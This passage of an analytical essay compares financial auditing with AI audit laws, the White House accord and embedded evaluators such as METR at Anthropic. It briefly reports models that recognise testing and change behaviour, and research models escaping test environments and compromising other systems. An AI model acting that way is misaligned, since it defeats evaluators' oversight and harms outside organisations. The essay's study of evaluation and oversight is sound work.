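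The reply is right that a low detection share doesn't prove that audits are useless. But it needs evidence of deterrence, which is hard to get when the law requires every listed company to have an audit. The fraud examiners' survey offers a little evidence. Victims with external audits had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without, and discovered the fraud after 12 months instead of 15. Yet all 18 controls in the survey, from codes of conduct to hotlines, were associated with lower losses. Well-run organizations probably adopt many of them together, so the survey can't show how much difference the audit itself made.

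The Gujarat results are better evidence that audits can deter, because plants cut their pollution once their auditors became more honest. But the results also limit how well the reply defends client-paid auditors. Plants were audited under the old rules too, and an audit can't deter a polluter who expects the auditor to report a passing number.

### Why an audit is not a guarantee

Some disappointment with auditors comes from the expectation gap, which means that readers expect more from an audit than it provides. An auditor can follow every standard and still miss a fraud because it checks only a sample. If ten of Tarn Valley's 1,000 largest invoices are fake and Lowe & Pike examines 60 of the 1,000 at random, it has a 54% chance of missing all ten. A good auditor would improve the odds by concentrating on the invoices most likely to be fake.

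Examining all 1,000 would cost much more and still might not be enough, because people who commit fraud usually hide it. In the fraud examiners' survey, 39% of cases involved forged paper documents, and only 11% had no attempt at concealment. If the dealer who supposedly owes the money is part of the scheme, he will confirm the debt when Lowe & Pike writes to ask.

Brenda Porter, an accounting scholar, pointed out in 1993 that the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver has three causes. Some people want things that no audit could reasonably provide, such as certainty. Others want something reasonable that the standards don't require, and sometimes auditors fail to meet the existing standards. Better public education would help only with the unreasonable expectations.

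The profession can fairly cite the expectation gap when an auditor tests a sensible sample and misses a clever forgery. The gap doesn't excuse the auditors in Gujarat who made up their readings. It also does little to excuse Andersen, because its executives had discussed Enron's off-balance-sheet financing months before investors learned how serious the problem was.

### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audits to check whether auditors meet the standards. The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), this share was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. *Big Four firms show significant improvement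 in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that it then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The two next-largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Auditors of brokerages did far worse. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the audits they chose that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

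None of these figures measures the share of all audits that are bad. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 of the firm's audits, with 48 picked because of risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team studying particular topics. They found three deficient audits, all among those picked for risk, and none had led to an opinion that proved wrong. The 12 random picks in 2024 produced no deficient audits either. That is reassuring about Deloitte's ordinary work, but with only 24 random audits over two years, the true rate of deficient audits could still be above 10%. Inspectors also review only parts of each audit, so they can miss problems.

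The sudden improvement in 2025 has made some people suspicious. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and says the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. He suspects that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC may have removed findings that the staff had proposed. The board dated the four firms' previous reports on the same day, but this year's dates were up to nine weeks apart.

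Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The firms had already been improving, and inspectors look at a different mix of audits each year, which makes comparisons unreliable. But outsiders can't check which explanation is right, a serious weakness in a system meant to reassure them. Comparisons may soon become harder still, because the PCAOB's chairman said in April that inspectors should draw on the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

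The prospect of an inspection may make auditors more careful, even if the published rates are imperfect. Some governments would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but it agrees with what happened in Gujarat.

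### What made private checking more truthful

The Gujarat reform differed from US auditing at almost every point where the auditor might be tempted:

| Condition | Gujarat reform | Audits of US public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The company's independent directors |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate that covers the work | The company, at a negotiated fee |
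| Who checks the auditor | Colleges that measured the pollution again | Inspectors who read the auditor's files |
| What accuracy earns | Up to 50% more than the least accurate auditors | No direct bonus, though bad work can bring discipline |

The difference in how the auditors are checked may matter most. PCAOB inspectors have only the papers the auditor kept and what the company has published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether a badly supported opinion was also wrong. If Lowe & Pike's file contains a convincing record of a stock count that never took place, an inspector may accept it, but someone sent to count the pumps would not.

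Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep attracting clients. And assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. The experiment never tested the parts separately, so this argument rests on economic reasoning, but it fits the failure of the old system, which produced false reports despite term limits and the threat of disqualification.

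Honest reports also changed behavior only where the regulator acted on them. Plants that polluted at more than ten times the limit faced closure warnings or power cuts in over 70% of cases, while plants just over the limit faced them less than 10% of the time. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose despite the more accurate reports.

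## Whom do AI auditors serve under the laws and pledges of 2026?

AI auditors mainly serve the companies that hire them. In 2026 Illinois ordered the largest AI developers to undergo yearly audits, California passed two laws on who may assess AI systems, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. All these arrangements let the developer choose its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The arrangements differ in who can read the report and whether anyone can punish a careless auditor.

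The Illinois law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The news organization CalMatters reproduces both California laws. *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a registry of AI auditors, and *SB 813* (2026) lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The White House accord dates from September 29.

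| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The audited company | The assessed company, if it wants an assessment | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to the result | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The developer |
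| What does the auditor check? | Compliance with the Act's safety rules, and internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | The risks of an AI system or model | Whether the developer's safety controls work |
| Who sees the report? | The state and the public, with redactions | The audited company | No rule for individual reports | A committee of the developer's board |
| Which conflicts does it bar? | A financial interest of either company in the other | Interests that impair independence, reviewing one's own work, job-seeking during the audit | The state will set criteria, including freedom from the assessed company's control | It sets no rules on conflicts |
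| Who can punish a bad audit? | Nobody, under the Act | The state can remove the auditor from the registry | The state can suspend or end the designation | Nobody |

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Of these four, only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. The state Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. From January 1, 2028, the law requires a yearly audit of any developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

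Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield AI, hires a firm called Osgood for its first audit. Osgood has to report whether Larkfield has "substantially complied" with the Act's safety rules. The most important rule is that Larkfield must publish a safety framework, which it writes itself, and follow it. Larkfield might promise to add safeguards before releasing any model that can complete more than 30 of 100 weapons-related tasks. If a model completed 45 and Larkfield released it without safeguards, Osgood would have to describe the breach, but it wouldn't have to judge whether 30 was a sensible limit. It is as if Tarn Valley Pumps wrote its own accounting rules and Lowe & Pike only checked that it had followed them.

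The Act lists ten subjects that Larkfield's framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models, so Larkfield can't leave out an awkward one. But all ten concern how the company handles catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The definition doesn't cover a criminal using Larkfield's model to steal one hospital patient's records, so the audit does little for that patient.

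Osgood is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, which is an improvement over voluntary assessments. But Larkfield may require Osgood's staff to work on its premises, and may restrict what they copy, take away or write down. These limits protect secrets that thieves and foreign governments want. They could also leave Osgood with too few records for anyone to check its work later, though Illinois has not created an inspector to do so.

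Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. Larkfield makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the cuts as far as secrecy allows. Even if state officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. In *Arthur Young*, by contrast, the Supreme Court let a federal agency read the auditor's notes.

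Even so, the public version could be more informative than a standard clean opinion on a company's accounts. It must describe Osgood's methods and conflicts of interest, assess Larkfield's internal controls, and explain each material breach. A reader could learn that Larkfield released a model too early and what reason it gave.

Under the Act's conflict rules, neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Larkfield can't make Osgood's fee depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in Larkfield would clearly count, but a $5 million consulting contract might not. Federal law bans many such contracts for financial auditors. The Act also doesn't limit how many years Osgood can audit Larkfield, or stop Osgood's lead auditor from taking a job at Larkfield.

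If Larkfield skips the audit, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for Osgood if the audit is careless.

Osgood can't block a release either. A listed company needs an acceptable audit opinion to satisfy the SEC's filing rules, but Larkfield can release a model in March whatever Osgood writes in December. A critical report could still cost Larkfield money, because the attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework.

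The timing is a more serious problem. Suppose Osgood finds out in October that Larkfield will release a model the following week without the weapons-knowledge test that its framework requires. The Illinois law has no step like the one in section 10A that eventually brings a serious illegal act to the SEC's attention. The state might not learn of the missing test until it received the audit report months later, unless a Larkfield employee reported it or Larkfield admitted it in the summary of risk assessments that it must publish when it releases the model.

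### California regulates audits that it doesn't require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, according to CIO Dive. They set rules for AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. Cooley, a law firm, notes that neither California's main law on frontier AI nor New York's requires developers to have independent audits. Under SB 813, nobody has to hire an independent verification organization, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary.

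Under AB 1405, anyone who offers or carries out a "covered" audit from 2029 must first join California's registry. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. If Larkfield hires Osgood to check whether it follows the state's rules on safety frameworks, Osgood must register. If Larkfield hires a laboratory to give its model 100 hacking tasks and count how many it completes, the laboratory probably doesn't have to register, because it is testing the model and not the company's controls. Many AI evaluators therefore probably won't have to register.

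AB 1405's conflict rules for the auditors it covers are much more detailed than those in Illinois. Osgood can't audit Larkfield if it has any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count. It also can't audit a system it helped design. An engineer who leaves Larkfield for Osgood must wait 12 months before auditing the work they were responsible for.

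The rule is weaker for people who move in the other direction. Osgood's staff can't look for a job at Larkfield during the audit, but they can as soon as it ends, so the lead auditor could sign a favorable report on Friday and phone Larkfield about a job on Monday. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made auditors wait 12 months. Even accounting's one-year wait for top finance jobs is stricter than the final version.

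AB 1405 requires Osgood's report to describe the limits of the audit, including any gaps in the access that Larkfield allowed. An outsider would need to know those limits before trusting the result, but the law doesn't require Osgood to give the report to the state or the public, only to Larkfield.

This also makes the law harder to enforce. California's Government Operations Agency may investigate an auditor when it receives a complaint, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. Larkfield is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and people whom a bad audit might endanger probably won't have seen the report. That leaves Osgood's own employees, whom the law protects if they report their firm. An investigator should be able to check Osgood's work, because the firm must keep the evidence behind its conclusions for ten years. If the agency finds a violation, it can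 refer the case to the attorney general or, after giving Osgood a chance to fix the problem, remove the firm from the registry.

SB 813 requires the agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating organizations as competent to assess AI risks, and procedures for dropping them, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports or poor cybersecurity. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies may stop one another from shaping the standards to suit a single company, but they all have an interest in audits that are cheap and easy to pass.

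Each designated organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. The law doesn't require the organization to reveal what it found at any developer, so Californians might learn who funds Osgood but not whether Larkfield passed.

### The legal shield that California dropped

Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have made these organizations much more powerful. In one draft, a developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. In a later draft, certification would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff could have tried to rebut it. The enacted law says only that an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

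Dropping the liability shield helped injured people and probably also helped auditors stay honest. If developers could use a certificate to defeat a $100 million lawsuit, they would want one from the most lenient certifier they could find, even if nobody respected its work.

But the shield would also have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits, and the final law gives them only a weak one. An audit can even weaken a developer's position in court. Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and that reports could be "roadmaps for regulators". A cautious lawyer at Larkfield might well advise against commissioning a report that lists 12 unsolved problems when no law requires it. This is a good argument for making audits compulsory, as Illinois has, because a voluntary system tends to attract the companies with the least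 to hide.

More states may follow Illinois. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". OpenAI said in September that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, CIO Dive reports. The Illinois Act already lets developers follow state-approved federal rules instead, but the state may approve only rules that require independent audits roughly as strict as its own, or stricter. Congress could still override state law with weaker requirements.

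### Outside evaluators in the European Union

The EU has relied more on outside testing than on audits of frontier developers. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

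The developer picks the evaluators, and the main reader of their results is the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The AI Office is a better audience than the client alone because it can demand changes. But the code has no penalty for evaluators who test carelessly. EU law is stricter with the largest online platforms and search engines, which must have independent audits under the Digital Services Act, as Cooley points out.

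### What six companies promised the White House

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

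1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the other three.

This closely resembles the arrangement at a listed company, except that a listed company's audit committee must also choose the outside auditor. The accord gives directors the auditor's reports but doesn't clearly let them choose the auditor, so managers could still do so. It also doesn't provide for publishing the auditor's findings. Because it accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, one company could pay for a full review of its controls while another paid only for some tests.

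The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

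Oddly, each company is to hire an auditor a month before it must settle the standards its controls should meet, and possibly before the committee's directors have met. An early start could let the auditor influence the standards, but auditors shouldn't help design what they will later check. Stan also notes that the companies haven't set a date for the auditors to finish.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a company hires a weak auditor, or none at all, the most likely penalty is embarrassment, and the White House may not be eager to embarrass its allies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee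 aligned with Trump. A regulator with similar ties to a company it oversaw would struggle to appear independent, though the donation doesn't prove that the administration would protect OpenAI.

In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or limit the assessment to questions it expected to pass. Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and could profit from a stricter accord.

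Desai is right about the gap, even though she has an interest in filling it. That interest matters more in judging the remedy, because a rule that only accredited firms could do this work would bring Schellman customers and might exclude a small research group that is better at finding dangerous abilities in a model. Desai does accept that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

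### Can anyone audit without standards?

The AI and software industry objects, more basically, that AI auditors have too few standards to audit against. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members might have to pay for audits, opposed AB 1405 in 2025. In comments quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. It preferred impact assessments, which companies often write themselves.

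The objection is partly true. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Osgood can learn from accountants' standards how to gather and record evidence, but not how many weapons-related tasks a model must complete before it is too dangerous to release. AB 1405 allows for such gaps by requiring auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

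Still, financial auditing didn't begin with good standards either. Auditors made it standard practice to observe inventory only after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, five years after Congress first required certified accounts. If Congress had waited for auditors to learn how to catch such a fraud, it might have waited a long time. But investors lost money before auditors learned that lesson, and people may die if AI auditors learn the same way. It would be better to test the methods before anyone relies on them, and Illinois has given developers and auditors until 2028 to practice.

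Some standards are being developed. Desai describes a new joint offering from the AICPA, the accountants' association, and the company AIUC. It combines the accountants' established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests suit a changing system better than a yearly audit, but a developer can still release something new in the months between tests.

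### Does any of them create a duty to the public?

None of the four US arrangements states that an AI auditor's first duty is to the public. AB 1405 comes closest, in its special rules for accountants. A licensed accountant who audits an AI system can satisfy the law's independence rules by following professional standards, including the AICPA's code and its requirements on "the public interest". The law requires auditors without an accounting license, such as engineers, to be independent, objective and impartial, but doesn't specify for whose benefit. It makes little sense for the duty to depend on the auditor's profession, since a missed danger is just as serious whoever missed it.

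California could fix this without another law. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt further professional standards that registered auditors would have to follow, on matters such as integrity and conduct. The agency could probably use that power to require every registered auditor to put public safety ahead of the client's wishes, much as engineers' codes do.

None of the four gives injured people a new right to sue an auditor. SB 315 rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the Act, but it doesn't affect existing legal rights. Suppose Osgood carelessly fails to notice that Larkfield skipped its weapons tests, and a criminal later uses the model to kill 60 people. Their families could still try to sue Osgood under section 324A, the rule on carelessly performing services that protect others. The Act might help them, because Osgood could hardly deny that an audit of how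 a company manages catastrophic risks is meant to protect people. Causation would be harder to prove, since Larkfield didn't need Osgood's approval to release the model.

The California laws don't settle the matter either. SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence in lawsuits over the development, modification or use of an AI system, which are usually against the developer or user. Under the same law, failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself make anyone liable. AB 1405 neither gives injured people a right to sue an auditor nor protects the auditor from such lawsuits.

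Auditors would also need legal protection to put the public first. Neither state gives AI audit firms protection like section 10A's against lawsuits for warning officials about a client, and Illinois lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on their auditors. Larkfield could sue Osgood for breach of contract if Osgood told the state in October about the untested model, while keeping quiet would expose Osgood only to uncertain claims from people who had not yet been hurt.

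## Should AI evaluators owe their first loyalty to the public?

AI evaluators who invite the public to rely on their findings should put public safety ahead of a developer's wishes. Those who only advise a developer privately owe the public less, though even they shouldn't stay silent about a grave danger. The best-known evaluators already publish conclusions that developers may dislike. But developers can cut evidence from the reports and end the evaluators' access, and an evaluator who finds a danger just before a release may have nobody to report it to.

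### Four kinds of evaluator

People use "evaluator" for several jobs that should carry different duties. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a nerve agent. It could pay Osgood for a confidential memo, which would make Osgood a private consultant. Osgood could instead test the model as a research organization and publish the results. A law or industry standard could require Larkfield to appoint Osgood as its auditor. Or Larkfield could let a government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the model.

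For AI evaluators, as for auditors, the moral case for a duty to strangers depends mainly on whether they invite strangers to rely on a statement and see evidence that those strangers can't see. The case is stronger if they can also withhold approval.

| Role | Invites the public to rely on it? | Sees private evidence? | Can withhold an approval the developer needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultant | No | Usually | No |
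| Research evaluator that publishes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Appointed auditor | Yes, if the report is public | Yes | Only if a law or a customer demands a good report |
| Government institute | Yes, if it publishes | Often | Only if a law gives it that power |

Developers can easily blur the first two roles. If Osgood writes a private memo and Larkfield then advertises that "Osgood tested this model", the public will rely on work that Osgood didn't offer them. Osgood should either forbid Larkfield to use its name or do the work carefully enough for the public to rely on.

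The staff of a government institute already work for the public, but they may still need the developer's cooperation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the two institutes' testing as a partnership and says it materially improved the security of Anthropic's systems. An institute that needs Larkfield's permission to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though the company pays it no fee.

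### What METR and others agree to

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the clearest example of a research evaluator that publishes. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have provided access and tokens, which are in effect credit for using their models. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

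METR's access has grown quickly. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw "chains of thought", the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

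In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Such "embedded" evaluators work inside a developer, with access comparable to an employee's. By mid-October, six METR staff were embedded at Anthropic.

Evaluators had wanted this because they often saw a model too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that a model could do serious damage inside the company long before then. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model alone can't assess. Apollo's *The Need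 for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and adapt their behavior.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. In the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credited the companies with reporting these incidents but noted that outsiders had no way to discover or verify them.

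Evaluators who get greater access also take on confidentiality obligations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer built it, and they refer to it by a codename.

Developers also review reports before publication. The redactions from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

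The redactions mattered more in November 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

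These terms still let METR contradict Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions.

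### Is Anthropic's arrangement real oversight?

Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), published on the law and security site Just Security, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything because some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The update adds that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

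*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. That is a real protection, and the November reports suggest that METR uses it. But readers who see a verdict without its evidence have to trust METR much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. An auditor's clean opinion requires similar trust, but readers know which accounting rules the auditor applied, and an inspector can review the auditor's file later.

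*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No," arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to withdraw. The comparison with accountants is fair. Gyges suspects that Anthropic's offer is therefore an attempt to avoid oversight, but this is less clear, since the company has let METR publish unwelcome findings.

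Payment is a bigger problem at Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also hired. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for embedded evaluators, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so alarming news about a leading model could hurt that side of its business. Accenture may be big enough not to need Anthropic's money, but Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts even though it didn't need Enron's money.

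So far, Anthropic's arrangement has given the public better information but little power. Nobody outside the company can use it to stop a release, and METR's access depends on the company's consent.

### The case for building an audit profession

Brundage and colleagues want a firmer approach, which they call frontier AI auditing. Third parties would rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would look at the whole company, because harm can arise from how a developer governs a model or secures its files, even if it never releases the model.

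The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. This scope is much broader than that of the Illinois law, which focuses on catastrophes, and could include cases where a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital patient's records.

Since not every audit can be equally thorough, Brundage and colleagues want each one to state its AI Assurance Level, or AAL:

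| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice, and their baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company more broadly | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
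| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's move into Anthropic's offices looks like a step from AAL-1 toward AAL-2. The labels could also reduce the expectation gap. If Osgood finds no problem at AAL-1, a reader can learn from the label that Larkfield might have deceived Osgood. But "AAL-1" sounds like a good grade to anyone who doesn't know the scale, so the report would have to explain the label in plain words.

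To stay independent, auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. Auditors would choose their own tests instead of just confirming the developer's, but the developer could correct factual errors. Auditors could publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

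Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards, so it might be as exposed to politics as the PCAOB was in 2025. But it could check auditors more effectively than the PCAOB, whose inspectors mostly read files. An AI inspector could take a saved copy of Larkfield's model and rerun a random 20% of Osgood's tests, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat remeasured the chimneys. This works only if someone else can repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

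### AEF-1 and its gaps

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The group's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Brundage.

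The letter asks that no frontier developer own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and be able to talk to the company's board promptly and without filtering. They should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even when they report bad news.

The letter's limits on redactions are looser than they first appear. It would set a time limit on the redaction process and allow redactions only to protect critical interests, but those interests include intellectual property. Anthropic could probably have defended most of its November redactions on that ground, since it was trying to keep research secrets from competitors. The time limit would stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely, but it wouldn't by itself make the redacted evidence public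 later.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of these groups, thinks the people involved are too close to the industry to be independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards and shared donors, and notes that the head of one organization, Guidelight, used to be an OpenAI adviser. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If Bak-Coleman is right, the check could miss it if Larkfield offered Osgood's lead tester four times their salary during the evaluation. California's new rules for registered auditors at least forbid looking for a job with the client during an audit.

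Some of these gaps would be easy to close. AEF-1 could ban job discussions during an evaluation and for a year afterward, and require donors to declare their investments. Excluding everyone who has worked in the industry is harder, because few other people know how to test these models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

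Bak-Coleman's strongest point is that no conflict-of-interest rule removes an evaluator's incentive to protect its future access. A donor-funded evaluator doesn't lose a fee when it upsets Larkfield, but Larkfield may not invite it back, and an evaluator without access has little to offer its donors. There are so few frontier developers that even a famous evaluator is like the audit firm with three clients, which could be better off signing false accounts.

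### Langenbucher's case against copying auditor liability

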